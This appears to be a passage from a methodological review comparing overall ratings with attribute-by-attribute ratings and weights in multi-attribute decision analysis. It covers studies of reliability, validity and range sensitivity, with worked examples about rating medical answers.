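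$$\sigma_V^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i^2 \, \sigma_{v_i}^2 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i^2 \, \sigma_{w_i}^2$$

Here $\sigma_{v_i}$ and $\sigma_{w_i}$ are the errors in the rating $v_i$ and the weight $w_i$. The ratings contribute the first sum and the weights contribute the second.

Suppose each of the five weights is 0.2, with an error of 0.04, and the reader rates an answer at 90, 80, 60, 40 and 30. The first sum is still 20 and the second is 33, so the total error rises from 4.5 to 7.3 points.

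This exaggerates the problem, because the formula treats the errors in the weights as independent. The weights have to sum to 1, so if one is too high, the others must be too low in total. If that offsetting error is spread evenly over the other four, the second sum is only about 5 and the total error is 5.0 points. Cho's worst case has the same flaw. He calculates that replacing one overall judgment with ratings and weights for two attributes could raise the error by as much as 22%. But his case puts both ratings at the top of the scale, where any weights that sum to 1 give the same total. If the weights must sum to 1 and Cho's other assumptions are unchanged, the largest possible increase is 12%.

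Errors in the weights therefore matter most when an option is very good on some attributes and poor on others. *Attribute conflict and preference uncertainty* similarly models people's uncertainty as random variation in their weights and in the shapes of their value functions. In simulations, a multiplicative version of this model reproduced an experimental finding that people are less certain about options whose attributes conflict. This makes trade-offs harder to measure, because only options with conflicting attributes reveal them.

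### How reliable is the overall rating?

The errors in the table are useful only when compared with the error in a single overall rating, which the theory doesn't give. Cho assumes that this error is the same as the error in a rating of one attribute, 10 points in this example, because the reader uses the same scale for both. But it could well be larger. Cho quotes the psychologist Roger Shepard, who argued in 1964 that people have little difficulty judging one attribute but are much worse at trading off several at once.

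The error in overall judgments could also be smaller. In *Estimating Utility Functions in the Presence of Response Error* (1987), people assessed air pollution policies that differed in cost to consumers, illness and deaths. Their direct assessments of the outcomes were quite reliable over two weeks. If a reader's overall ratings of medical answers have an error of only 7 points, one overall question is more reliable than five separate ratings with a strong halo effect.

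Five ratings also take more effort than one, so part of their advantage may come from collecting more answers. If five people each gave one overall rating with an independent error of 10 points, the average would have an error of 4.5 points, the same as one person's five independent ratings of separate attributes. Asking one person the same overall question five times in a row would reduce the error much less than asking about five separate attributes, because they would remember their first answer and repeat it.

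### What retests found

*Random Error in Holistic Evaluations and Additive Decompositions of Multi-attribute Utility* (Ravinder, 1992) tested the theory with two groups of people. Everyone evaluated a set of options both overall and through an additive model, which used their ratings of the separate attributes and their weights. They did both twice so that Ravinder could estimate the random error in each method. The options had three attributes in one group and five in the other. In both groups, the additive model had significantly less random error than the overall evaluations, so the noise in people's weights did not outweigh the benefit of averaging.

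The number of attributes made no significant difference to the additive model's error. With independent errors and equal weights, going from three attributes to five should have reduced the error by 23%. If the errors correlated at 0.5, the expected reduction would be only 5%, which could easily go undetected in an experiment. A fairly strong halo would be expected to produce this result, but the two groups were made up of different people, and differences between them could also have hidden an effect.

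Cho varied the number of attributes much more widely. His participants evaluated six hypothetical jobs in four ways, from a single overall rating to ratings on twelve very specific attributes. They repeated the task two weeks later. He measured consistency by the average absolute difference between a person's two scores for the same job and the correlation between their two sets of scores.

As the theory predicts, the absolute differences fell significantly as the number of attributes increased, and each further step of decomposition helped less than the one before. In Cho's best case, a second attribute cuts the error by 29%, a third by 18% and a fifth by only 10%. Ward Edwards, who developed SMART, had already suggested a rule of thumb that eight attributes are plenty and fifteen too many. Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988) had analysed probability judgments in a similar way in *The Reliability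 of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*. According to Cho, they concluded that extra components reduce error only up to a point, and that the benefit is greatest when people can judge the components more precisely than the whole.

However, the correlations did not change significantly. Cho concluded that decomposition makes each job's score steadier but may not make the ranking of the jobs more consistent, and people choosing a job need the ranking.

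Both results can be true if decomposition also narrows the range of scores. Suppose a person's overall ratings of the six jobs run from 20 to 90 and change by 10 points on average between sessions. Most jobs are good in some ways and bad in others, so averages of the ratings on twelve attributes might run only from 45 to 65 and change by 3 points. The scores change less between sessions, but the gaps between the jobs shrink by about the same proportion, so the ranking is no more stable.

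Some of the error may also affect every job alike. Someone in a better mood might give all six jobs 5 more points, which would count as a difference of 5 points but leave the correlation unchanged. With only six jobs, each person's correlation is very noisy, so Cho could have missed a real improvement.

Decomposition doesn't always compress scores. Cho describes a 1980 experiment by Pitz and colleagues in which people's overall ratings of apartments were less sensitive to differences between the apartments than scores calculated from an additive model. He also cites a 1983 study by Balzer, Rohrbaugh and Murphy, in which evaluations derived from separate judgments were more stable over time than direct ones. The 1983 study supports the claim that separate judgments are more reliable, but neither study varied the number of attributes, so they don't show how far to decompose.

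Someone who divides a judgment into twelve attributes also has more chances to leave out something important or combine the parts wrongly, and a retest would not reveal these errors. *On Decomposition and Aggregation Error in Estimation* (Mosleh and Bier, 1992) points out that how far a judgment is divided and how the parts are recombined can both significantly change an estimate. Cho's analysis covers only the errors in people's answers, because it assumes that the attributes and the formula are right.

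### Do different people agree more?

Agreement between raters is a separate kind of reliability, and one that particularly interests funding agencies. The US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, once refused to have reviewers rate proposals on separate criteria because nobody had compared this method with overall ratings on scientific material. Arkes, Shaffer and Dawes (2006) made that comparison in *Comparing holistic and disaggregated ratings in the evaluation of scientific presentations*. At a scientific convention, some people gave each presentation one overall rating, while others rated it on five criteria.

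In four of the six sessions, raters agreed with each other more when they gave separate ratings, and three of those differences were statistically significant. The difference was also significant across all six sessions together. In a second experiment, which used posters, separate ratings again produced more agreement, but the difference was not significant.

The separate ratings also had a smaller variance in 35 of 43 sessions. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because an average of five ratings usually varies less than a single rating. The agreement figures are more informative, because they depend on whether raters agree about which presentations are good and which are bad.

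Higher agreement can also come from removing real differences in values. The two readers of the ibuprofen answers differ only in their weights. If they rate the attributes separately and an analyst applies their average weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 to both sets of ratings, A scores 0.61 and B scores 0.59 for both readers. They now agree perfectly, but only because the analyst has replaced their different weights with the average. A funding agency might want this, because it can decide how much originality should count. Someone trying to learn people's trade-offs would lose that information. They can avoid this by also asking each person for weights, though the weights then add their own error.

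In *Assessing the merits and faults of holistic and disaggregated judgments* (2010), Arkes, González-Vallejo and colleagues ran two experiments in which the same people used both methods to evaluate colleges on four characteristics. Participants gave overall ratings, rated each characteristic separately, assigned it importance points, and compared the colleges in pairs. The four characteristics explained more of the variation in the combined separate ratings than in the overall ratings, whether or not the importance points were used as weights. This suggests that people applied a more consistent rule when they rated the characteristics separately. But the result is partly due to the method, because a sum of ratings of four characteristics is almost bound to follow those characteristics closely.

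The paired comparisons are a better test because they are also overall judgments, so we might expect them to match the overall ratings. With 10 colleges, they instead matched the combined separate ratings more closely. With 60 colleges, that advantage disappeared. The benefit of separate ratings may depend on how many items people have to judge.

A third experiment, on rating job applicants, looked at why people like overall ratings. The researchers suspected that overall ratings make it easier to let in appealing considerations that should not count. Separate ratings generally distinguished more sharply between the most and least relevant information about the applicants, but participants in all three experiments preferred to give overall ratings. An organisation that switches to separate ratings should expect some resistance from its raters, even if their judgments become more consistent.

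### Experienced markers

More recent evidence from university marking is less favourable to separate ratings. *Assessor experience, not rubric type, determines grading reliability in biosciences coursework* (Chamberlain, Francis and Herrick, 2026) analysed four years of marks for undergraduate essays. Two assessors marked each essay independently. For 212 essays they used a guide that described the overall quality expected at each grade, and for 62 a guide with separate criteria. With either guide, they gave every essay both an overall mark and a mark built up from the criteria.

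The two marks for the same essay did not differ significantly, regardless of the guide used or the assessor's experience. Experienced assessors agreed more closely with the final grade than less experienced ones did, and the researchers concluded that experience is the main factor in reliability.

The study doesn't show that the two methods are equally reliable. Each assessor gave both marks, so someone who had already decided that an essay deserved 65 could choose criterion marks that came to about 65, which would be a halo effect. Two methods can also give the same average marks but differ in how much the marks vary between assessors. The finding about experience depends on how the university set the final grade, because experienced assessors' marks would naturally be closer to that grade if they had more say in it. Even so, the study suggests that separate criteria may change very little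 when the same person fills in both parts of the form at the same time. The convention study avoided this problem because each person used only one method.

### Rating one attribute across many items

In most of these studies, people could judge all the attributes of one item before moving on to the next. Alternatively, each rater can score a single attribute across many items. Wang, Baharav and colleagues (2022), in *Allocation Schemes in Analytic Evaluation*, call this segmented allocation and compare it with holistic allocation, in which each rater scores every attribute of fewer items. Both are forms of decomposed elicitation, because a formula combines the scores.

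Suppose five raters score 100 medical answers on five attributes. If each rater scores 20 answers on all five attributes, one person's general impression of an answer affects all five of its ratings. With the halo from the earlier example, the average of the five has an error of 7.7 points. If each rater instead scores all 100 answers on one attribute, the five ratings of an answer come from five people, whose impressions may differ. The errors should then be closer to independent, and the error in the average closer to 4.5 points. Both designs need 500 ratings.

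Wang and colleagues tested a different benefit, that raters learn what is normal by seeing more items. They recruited 200 people through Prolific, a research recruitment website, and told them that 1,000 job applicants had scores between 0 and 300. The participants then saw some of these scores, all between 200 and 300, and guessed which fifth of the applicants each score belonged to. One group saw 5 scores and the other saw 20, on pages of five. Participants didn't know in advance how many scores they would see, so the group that saw 20 had no reason to put less effort into the first page.

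Guesses were wrong by an average of 1.14 fifths in the group with 5 scores and 0.84 in the group with 20. In the larger set, the average error fell from 0.95 on the first page to 0.74 on the last. People could change earlier answers, which helped, especially on the first page, but did not remove the gap. Raters who have seen only a few items are therefore likely to use different standards from one another, and an item's score will depend partly on who rated it.

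This experiment supports only part of the case for rating one attribute at a time. The participants judged bare numbers on a single attribute, so the experiment could not show whether separating attributes weakens the halo effect. A rater who scored all five attributes of 20 answers would also see 20 examples of each attribute, so rating one attribute at a time helps here only by letting a rater see more answers for the same number of ratings.

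Wang and colleagues propose that shuffling the items might make the judgments still more reliable, but they did not test this. When one rater scores every attribute of an item, any effect of the item's position applies to all its scores. With a separate rater for each attribute, each rater can see the items in a different order, so these effects partly average out.

Assigning raters by attribute also has a drawback, because a rater who sees everything about an applicant can stop early if the first attribute is poor. In simulations with 200 applicants and two attributes, raters looked at the second attribute only for those who did best on the first. When the attributes were highly correlated, this saved a lot of work and rarely missed the best applicant. But stopping early helps only if the aim is to find the best items. Estimating trade-offs requires the second rating too, particularly when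 it conflicts with the first.

For medical answers, reading probably takes the most time. Scoring by answer requires 100 readings in the example, while scoring by attribute requires 500, because all five raters have to read every answer. If they do, each could also score all five attributes, giving 25 ratings per answer. Even with the same strong halo in each person's ratings, the error in an answer's average would be $7.7/\sqrt{5}$, or about 3.5 points, compared with 4.5 points when each rater scores one attribute. Assigning raters by attribute makes most sense when they can judge their attribute without reading the whole item, as when one examiner marks the same question in every student's paper. Wang and colleagues add that the time lost in switching between items or attributes depends on the software and on how different the attributes are, but they did not measure that time.

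The design also changes which applicants a biased rater harms. Wang and colleagues analysed a case with two raters and two equally informative attributes, in which one rater might be biased against half of the applicants. If the bias can affect only one attribute, assigning raters by attribute is never worse at finding the best applicant than assigning them whole applicants. If it can affect both, assigning by attribute may be worse. In an extreme case, the biased rater gives every applicant from the disadvantaged group a zero. Those who get the fair rater escape the bias when raters score whole applicants, but when raters score attributes, everyone in the group loses half their total, and the best of them can win only by being more than twice as good as the best applicant from the other group. Assigning raters by attribute is then better only if the chance of such a large gap is above one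 in four.

Finally, Wang and colleagues recommend the design only where raters can evaluate each attribute independently, and they note that reviewers of scientific papers usually have to read the whole paper. Some medical answers also have to be read as a whole. A rater who looks only for safety warnings would give full marks to a careful warning about the wrong medicine, and would probably do so again on a retest.

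## Does decomposition give more accurate weights?

Steadier judgments aren't necessarily more accurate, because a person could give the same wrong weights every time. To test accuracy, researchers can check whether different methods give similar results for the same person (convergent validity), whether the weights predict choices the person makes separately (predictive validity), or whether the results match an outside standard (criterion validity).

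*Four Methods for Assessing Multi-Attribute Utilities* (Fischer, 1972) uses investment to explain the outside standard. An investor may judge shares by their price relative to earnings, their profit growth and their dividends, but only because these predict returns. An analyst can later check which weights would have picked the most profitable shares. Nothing similar exists for the ibuprofen answers, because no later event shows how many minutes of reading an avoided error was worth to the reader. Outside standards are therefore rare. In 1972 Fischer knew of only two experiments that had used one, and in both, separate judgments did slightly better than overall ones.

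### Why overall ratings can't be the standard

Most early researchers calculated a score for each option from a person's separate judgments, then correlated these scores with the same person's overall ratings. According to Fischer, the average correlations typically ranged from the low 0.80s to the high 0.90s.

This comparison is circular because it uses overall ratings as the standard of accuracy. The main argument for decomposition is that overall ratings are noisy and leave out things people care about. If that is true, accurate weights should disagree with those ratings. Suppose the first reader would, on reflection, give weights of 0.5 to errors, 0.3 to warnings and 0.2 to reading time, but forgets to look for missing warnings when rating whole answers. If the three attributes are uncorrelated and vary equally, scores from the reader's considered weights correlate at only 0.87 with the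 overall ratings. Scores from the same weights with warnings set to zero correlate perfectly, so the comparison favours weights that repeat the reader's mistake.

The separate judgments may also be wrong. A reader who notices that a warning is about the wrong medicine can give a sensible overall rating that no additive model would reproduce. A disagreement between the separate judgments and the overall rating therefore doesn't show which is wrong.

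Random error also limits the agreement. If a reader rates the same answers twice and the two sets of ratings correlate at 0.64, even a perfect model can't be expected to correlate with either set at more than $\sqrt{0.64}$, or 0.8. In a 1971 experiment by Huber, Daneshgar and Ford, the correlations between separate and overall judgments were only in the low 0.60s. Fischer thought these low correlations might well reflect noise in the overall judgments rather than a weakness of decomposition.

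### Agreement between methods

In his first experiment, Fischer also checked how well methods of the same type agreed, so that he did not have to treat overall ratings as the benchmark. Five students judged hypothetical compact cars that differed in three or nine attributes, such as fuel economy, acceleration and rear-seat comfort. They rated each whole car from 0 to 100, said how many dollars better or worse it was than a standard car, and chose the odds at which they would gamble on getting the best car or the worst one instead of taking that car. They then made the same three kinds of judgment about the separate attributes.

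Fischer converted all the results to a 100-point scale. For the cars with nine attributes, the median differences between the three decomposed methods were 6 to 9 points, compared with 9 to 15 points between the three overall methods. But the decomposed methods did not agree better on the order of the cars. Cho's retests similarly gave steadier scores but no clear gain in the consistency of the rankings.

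Methods can also agree because they share a fault. All three decomposed methods in this experiment added up the attributes, so their results would have been wrong in similar ways for any car whose attributes interacted.

In Fischer's second experiment, ten students evaluated 27 job offers that combined three salaries, three cities and three types of work. They rated five of the offers twice, which showed how much agreement was possible, and their ratings changed by 6 points on average. The additive scores from their separate judgments differed from their overall ratings by a median of 7 points, nearly as close as the students' own repeat ratings. An additive model also accounted for 99.2% of the systematic variation in the overall ratings. *Convergent validation of decomposed multi-attribute utility assessment procedures* (Fischer, 1977) again found that separate judgments and overall ratings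 gave very similar values to jobs with three attributes.

These results suggest that separate questions can capture people's overall judgments. They are only weak evidence that separate questions do better than overall judgments, because people can easily keep three attributes in mind. Decomposition should help most when there are too many attributes to consider at once.

Two larger health studies found much less agreement. Both compared swing weighting with a discrete choice experiment, in which people choose repeatedly between complete options and researchers infer the weights from their choices. In *Discrete choice experiment versus swing-weighting*, Whichello, Smith and colleagues (2023) gave both tasks, covering seven attributes of blood sugar monitors, to 459 Dutch adults with diabetes. Half of them did the choice experiment first.

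Cost and precision were the most important attributes with both methods. But the most important attribute had 14.9 times the weight of the least important one in the choices, and only 1.4 times in the swing task. The monthly cost ranged from €25 to €250. If cost was the most important attribute and people valued each euro equally, the improvement in the least important attribute was worth about €15 a month based on their choices and about €161 based on their swing points. A health service deciding whether to pay for that improvement could therefore decide differently depending on which method it used.

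Whichello and colleagues considered the choice experiment more informative because it separated the attributes more clearly, and participants found it easier. But weights can be more clearly separated without being more accurate. People who start at 100 points and move down in small steps will give weights that are too even. People who simplify their choices by looking only at cost and precision will appear to care nothing about the other attributes. Either tendency could explain the gap, and the study had no further choices or outside standard to show which weights were more accurate.

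*Comparing Discrete Choice Experiment with Swing Weighting to Estimate Attribute Relative Importance* (Veldwijk, Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports similar results from 307 lung cancer patients in Italy and Belgium. The patients weighed the chance of surviving five years against how they would receive the treatment and side effects such as extreme tiredness. Survival came first with both methods, and the choice experiment again produced larger differences between the weights. The researchers also compared each patient's two rankings of the five attributes. Weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.53 and 0.55. Patients who all put survival first could therefore still seem to rank the side effects quite differently depending on the task.

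Relying on agreement between methods can also favour the wrong one. In *Comparison of Weighting Judgments in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Borcherding, Eppel and von Winterfeldt (1991) had 200 people weight attributes for choosing a nuclear waste site in the United States, using importance ratios, swing weighting, trade-offs and pricing out. Pricing out was the outlier, so a researcher who relied on agreement would have discarded it. But it came closest to the weights given by managers at the Department of Energy. Importance ratios and swing weighting agreed with each other but were further from the managers' weights.

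The researchers called this external validity, but the managers' weights were also judgments. If the managers had thought about the sites in terms of money, pricing out would have had an advantage. Managers may also value costs or environmental damage differently from other people, and then even a method that measured the participants' values perfectly would not match the managers' weights. The researchers recommended combining pricing out with trade-off questions in which an analyst helps people correct their inconsistencies, because trade-offs had been the least consistent of the four methods. None of the methods used overall ratings of complete sites, so the experiment shows that how people are asked about attributes matters, but it doesn't show whether separate questions work better than overall ones.

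### Predicting people's choices

Schoemaker and Waid (1982), in *An Experimental Comparison of Different Approaches to Determining Weights*, compared overall and separate questions more directly. Their 70 participants evaluated hypothetical college applicants on verbal and quantitative test scores, school grades and extracurricular activities. The researchers obtained weights in five ways:

- regression on 10 or 15 overall ratings
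- Keeney and Raiffa's trade-offs
- the analytic hierarchy process
- dividing 100 points among the attributes
- equal weights, which required no questions.

Each participant also compared 20 pairs of applicants, saying which was better and by how much. The researchers paid incentives to encourage careful answers.

The methods gave systematically different weights, but on average they predicted the comparisons about equally well, except for equal weights, which did clearly worse. Dividing 100 points among four attributes worked about as well as analysing 10 or 15 overall ratings. This is modest evidence for asking about attributes separately, because the test should have favoured weights from overall ratings, since comparing two complete applicants is also an overall judgment.

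Participants could choose a curve to describe how the value of each attribute rose with its level, but models with these more detailed curves predicted less accurately than models with straight lines. People also tended to distrust the methods they found difficult.

Twenty comparisons per person are enough to compare the methods across 70 people, but not to find the best method for any one person. If a person's weights have an 80% probability of predicting each comparison correctly, that person's score will typically vary by about 9 percentage points by chance. Like overall ratings, the comparisons can also miss attributes that people overlook. Someone who overlooks extracurricular activities when rating applicants will probably overlook them when comparing applicants too, so weights that leave out the attribute will still appear to predict well.

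Marketing researchers have studied products with more attributes. They call weights "self-explicated" when people state them directly, attribute by attribute, and an analyst doesn't derive them from choices or ratings as in conjoint analysis. In *Adaptive Self-Explication of Multi-attribute Preferences*, Srinivasan and Netzer (2007) developed a version that adds a few paired comparisons adapted to each person. They tested it on digital cameras with 12 attributes, and it correctly predicted people's top choices 35% to 52% more often than the three methods they compared it with. These are relative gains, so if another method predicted 40% of the top choices, the new one would predict 54% to 61%.

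Two of the three rival methods were forms of conjoint analysis, so the result shows that separate questions can predict complete choices better than overall questions do. The third was the traditional self-explicated approach, which also asks about one attribute at a time. The new method beat that one too, so its success must have depended partly on how its questions measured the differences between attributes.

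In some problems, overall ratings can't provide usable weights. John and Edwards (1978), in *Subjective Versus Statistical Importance Weights*, describe how Edwards helped the Los Angeles school board compare seven desegregation plans on 144 attributes. Seven overall ratings could not determine 144 weights, however carefully the board members made them. But the board members could state the weights directly, and they found doing so useful for thinking about what they wanted.

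### Teaching people the right answer

John and Edwards also found a way to create an outside standard, which was to teach people the weights. In their first experiment, nine students learned to price imaginary diamonds. Each diamond had scores from 0 to 10 for cut, colour, clarity and carat, which measures weight. A student guessed the price, saw the true price and moved on to the next diamond, 100 times in all. A computer calculated the prices in dollars from the formula

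$$\text{price} = 200\,\text{cut} + 50\,\text{colour} + 100\,\text{clarity} + 400\,\text{carat} + 500 + \text{error}$$

The random error had a standard deviation of 300. The students never saw the formula. Afterwards, they ranked the four attributes and gave them importance ratios, as in SMART. John and Edwards then used each student's weights to value the diamonds and correlated the results with values from the true weights.

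| Source of the weights | Median correlation with values from the true weights |
|---|---|
| Regression on the student's price guesses | 0.97 |
| Stated importance ratios | 0.94 |
| Stated ranking | 0.94 |
| Carat only | 0.86 |
| Equal weights | 0.76 |

Most of the students could state weights that they had learned only from examples. Psychologists at the time were arguing about whether people have any insight into their own judgments, and John and Edwards took this result as strong evidence that they do. But three of the nine students stated weights that fitted neither the formula nor their own guesses. All three ranked cut first, perhaps because of their existing beliefs about real diamonds.

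The students' guesses were much less accurate than their weights. In the second half of the training, the median correlation between a student's guesses and the true prices was 0.76, while judging by carat alone would have given 0.84. The students had learned roughly what mattered but applied it inconsistently. A formula removes that inconsistency whether its weights come from separate questions or from regression. Regression did slightly better here, mainly because three students stated poor weights. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for using a formula than for asking people for the weights.

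It also tests something simpler than a value trade-off. The students were reporting what they had learned about prices, and they could see from the feedback when they were wrong. A patient deciding how much tiredness to accept for a better chance of survival gets no such feedback.

### Judging credit applicants

Eils and John (1978), in *A Criterion Validation of Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, used a real bank's model as their standard. Twenty-four groups of three students judged ten credit card applicants, each described by ten attributes, including credit rating, age, monthly spendable funds and years in the current job. Half the groups agreed on an overall ranking and a credit limit for each applicant. The others used SMART, scoring the applicants from 0 to 100 on each attribute and then giving the attributes importance ratios. Half the groups using each method also received advice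 on how to discuss disagreements.

The bank's model set a credit limit by combining a score based mainly on income with a "stability score", which the bank had developed by comparing 4,000 good accounts with 4,000 bad ones. The groups that judged the attributes separately matched the full model significantly better than the others. The judging method explained 36% of the variation in how well the groups matched the model, compared with 10% for the advice on discussion. The groups that judged applicants as a whole did particularly badly on the stability score, and their evaluations were negatively correlated with it.

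The result was less clear against the bank's other measures. Separate judgments had no advantage on the income-based score. They were somewhat closer to the credit limits that bank officers had granted, but the difference could have been due to chance. The standard may also have favoured decomposition, since a model that applies the same rule to everyone resembles a SMART calculation more than it resembles a group discussion.

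The SMART groups' weights made their results worse. Eils and John recalculated the scores with simpler weights and compared them with the bank's model again.

| Weights for the SMART groups' ratings | Average correlation with the full bank model | Average correlation with the stability score |
|---|---|---|
| Importance ratios | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| Four categories, from "not at all important" to "highly important" | 0.76 | 0.27 |
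| Ranks | 0.79 | 0.36 |
| Equal weights | 0.80 | 0.49 |

The students had no way to know which attributes predicted good accounts. Importance ratios let them put a lot of weight on the wrong ones, while simpler methods limited this error. One attribute, which covered whether applicants owned their home and had a telephone and an oil company credit card, correlated at 0.81 with the full model by itself. The groups could have matched the bank better by using that attribute and ignoring the other nine.

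Decomposition seems to have helped because it made the groups consider all ten attributes and combine them in the same way for every applicant. Lending is a convenient subject for such tests because banks eventually learn who repays, and *Evaluating credit applications* (Stillwell, Barron and Edwards, 1983) also used it to validate methods of eliciting weights. But students' ignorance about credit is weak evidence of how well people know their own values, because a reader can't be wrong about the value of a minute in the way a student can be wrong about which applicants repay.

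### Why different weights often give the same ranking

Equal weights did well in the credit study and badly with the diamonds and the college applicants. Robyn Dawes, a psychologist who studied predictions such as graduate students' performance, made the best-known case for them in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). He contrasted "proper" linear models, whose weights an analyst chooses to predict as accurately as possible, with "improper" ones, whose weights are set some other way. He presented evidence that even improper models predict numerical outcomes better than experts' intuition, and that equal weights are quite robust. His earlier bulletin, *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972), argued that even models with random weights do better than real judges.

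Geometry explains part of this. Suppose the attributes are uncorrelated and their values vary equally. If one set of weights is $w$ and another is $u$, the correlation between the two sets of scores is

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i u_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}}$$

This is the cosine of the angle between the two sets of weights, if we draw each as an arrow. A cosine falls slowly at first, from 1 at 0 degrees to 0.98 at 10, 0.94 at 20 and 0.87 at 30. The first reader's weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 are about 20 degrees from equal weights, so the scores correlate at 0.94. Decision analysts call this a flat maximum, because a graph of accuracy against the weights is nearly flat around its peak.

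Large errors in the weights still matter. Fischer simulated 1,000 options with three uncorrelated attributes. Scores from weights in the ratio 81:25:1 correlated at 0.98 with scores from weights in the ratio 9:5:1, but at only 0.76 with scores from equal weights. The 81:25:1 weights put most of the emphasis on one attribute. The diamond prices were a milder case of this, with carat counting for eight times as much as colour.

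Correlations between the attributes matter too. If accurate answers also tend to be short, the weights have little effect. The next table shows four answers to the ibuprofen question, each missing one warning, and their values for the first reader, the hurried reader from earlier (weights 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4), and someone with equal weights.

| Answer | Errors | Minutes | First reader | Hurried reader | Equal weights |
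|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0 | 2 | 0.810 | 0.770 | 0.767 |
| F | 1 | 3 | 0.645 | 0.615 | 0.617 |
| G | 2 | 5 | 0.440 | 0.380 | 0.400 |
| H | 3 | 4 | 0.355 | 0.385 | 0.383 |

Accuracy and speed correlate at 0.8 in this set. All three sets of weights rank E first and F second, and they differ only in how they rank the two worst answers. If E is available, we would choose it with any of the three sets.

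The second set includes the original answers A and B. It has the same numbers of errors as the first, but the more accurate answers now tend to be longer, so accuracy and speed correlate at −0.8.

| Answer | Errors | Minutes | First reader | Hurried reader | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5 | 0.690 | 0.530 | 0.567 |
| J | 1 | 4 | 0.605 | 0.535 | 0.550 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0.560 | 0.620 | 0.600 |
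| K | 3 | 3 | 0.395 | 0.465 | 0.450 |

The first reader now wants A and the hurried reader wants B. B also scores higher under equal weights, but choosing it gives the first reader 0.13 less value than A, a loss slightly larger than the value of avoiding a factual error.

Answer K has more errors than B and takes longer to read, so no reader with positive weights would choose it over B. Decision analysts say that B dominates K. Without K, the hurried reader's order of the other three is exactly the reverse of the first reader's, and the correlation between accuracy and speed falls from −0.80 to −0.98. In their review of weighting methods, John and Edwards describe a proof by Gary McClelland that removing dominated options generally leaves attributes strongly negatively correlated. Nobody needs weights to reject a dominated option, so weights matter most for the options that remain.

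The same point can be put in a formula. For two attributes whose values vary equally and correlate at $r$, the correlation between the scores from two sets of weights is

$$\frac{w_1u_1 + w_2u_2 + r\,(w_1u_2 + w_2u_1)}{\sqrt{(w_1^2 + w_2^2 + 2r\,w_1w_2)\,(u_1^2 + u_2^2 + 2r\,u_1u_2)}}$$

The first reader weights errors and time 5:2, and the hurried reader weights them 3:4. Their scores correlate at 0.98 when $r$ is 0.8, at 0.85 when $r$ is 0, and at 0.25 when $r$ is −0.8.

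A test with the wrong options can therefore make any weights look accurate. John and Edwards criticised a 1978 experiment by Neal Schmitt for this reason. Schmitt had also taught people a formula, and he found that four ways of obtaining weights were equally accurate. But all his attributes were positively correlated, so bad weights would have produced nearly the same scores as good ones. A set of comparisons between AI responses would have the same problem if the rejected response were usually worse in every respect.

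John and Edwards's second experiment varied the correlations between attributes. Four students learned diamond prices from a set in which colour and clarity correlated at 0.86. All eight methods of obtaining weights, including trade-offs and pricing out, produced values with median correlations of 0.94 or more with values from the true weights. With colour and clarity so highly correlated, the methods were almost certain to do well.

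Another four students learned from diamonds whose attributes conflicted. Colour and clarity correlated at −0.95, and cut and carat at −0.74. Prices based on equal weights now correlated only 0.28 with the true prices. These diamonds were also much harder to learn from, and only two of the four students learned the prices reasonably well. One of them gave accurate weights with every method, but the other's stated weights were much worse than the weights inferred from that student's price guesses. For the two who had learned little, the stated weights were better than the inferred ones, though still poor. John and Edwards considered the comparison inconclusive.

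## Do people adjust weights to the range of outcomes?

Weights matter most when attributes conflict, and stated weights have a well-documented fault, which is that people barely change them when the range of an attribute changes. In theory, a weight should shrink when its attribute's range does. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, derive a rule equivalent to

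$$w_i' = \frac{T_i \, w_i}{\sum_{j} T_j \, w_j}$$

Here $w_i$ is the old weight, $w_i'$ is the new weight, and $T_i$ is the value of the new range divided by the value of the old range. If value is linear in the outcome, $T_i$ is the width of the new range divided by the width of the old one.

Suppose every available answer to the ibuprofen question takes between 2 and 3 minutes to read. The range of reading time has fallen from five minutes to one, so the first reader's weight for reading time should fall from 0.20 to 0.04 before rescaling. The three weights are then 0.50, 0.30 and 0.04, and dividing them by their sum of 0.84 gives 0.595 for errors, 0.357 for warnings and 0.048 for reading time. An avoided error is still worth 3.125 minutes.

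If the reader keeps the old weights, one minute now carries the whole 0.20, while an error still carries 0.125. Avoiding an error is then worth only 0.625 minutes, or about 38 seconds. Relative to errors, each minute counts five times as much as it did before, although the reader's tastes have not changed.

### Measuring the adjustment

The usual measure of how well people follow the rule is the range sensitivity index (RSI), which comes from von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*. It is the adjustment that people make as a share of the adjustment they should make. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, gives a formula that uses the odds of a weight, $o = w/(1-w)$:

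$$\text{RSI} = \frac{o_{\text{stated}} - o_{\text{old}}}{o_{\text{required}} - o_{\text{old}}}$$

The odds are the ratio of one weight to the sum of the others. Because the range of reading times shrinks to a fifth, the odds for reading time should also fall to a fifth, from 0.25 to 0.05. If the reader lowers the weight only to 0.15, the odds fall to 0.176 and the RSI is 0.37, on a scale where 1 means full adjustment and 0 means none.

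Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt ran one of the earliest tests. They taught 24 psychology students to use SMART and told them clearly to take ranges into account. The students weighted six attributes of apartments and six of sites for a natural gas plant, then did both tasks again after the range of one attribute had changed. For example, the worst number of break-ins a year for an apartment was 20 in one version and 15 in the other. Twenty students followed the instructions well enough for their answers to be analysed, which gave 40 revised weights. Only one was correct, and only 19 moved in the right direction.

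The required changes were small, typically under 20%, so ordinary inconsistency could have hidden some real adjustment. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt therefore ran a much simpler test with three cars that differed only in fuel economy and weight. Students learned that the experimenter considered fuel economy twice as important as weight when the cars ranged from 10 to 30 miles per gallon. In the scenario, someone then found a way to double every car's fuel economy. The ratio should have become 4 to 1, but of the 34 students in one group, 24 said the importance weights should not change and five gave the right answer.

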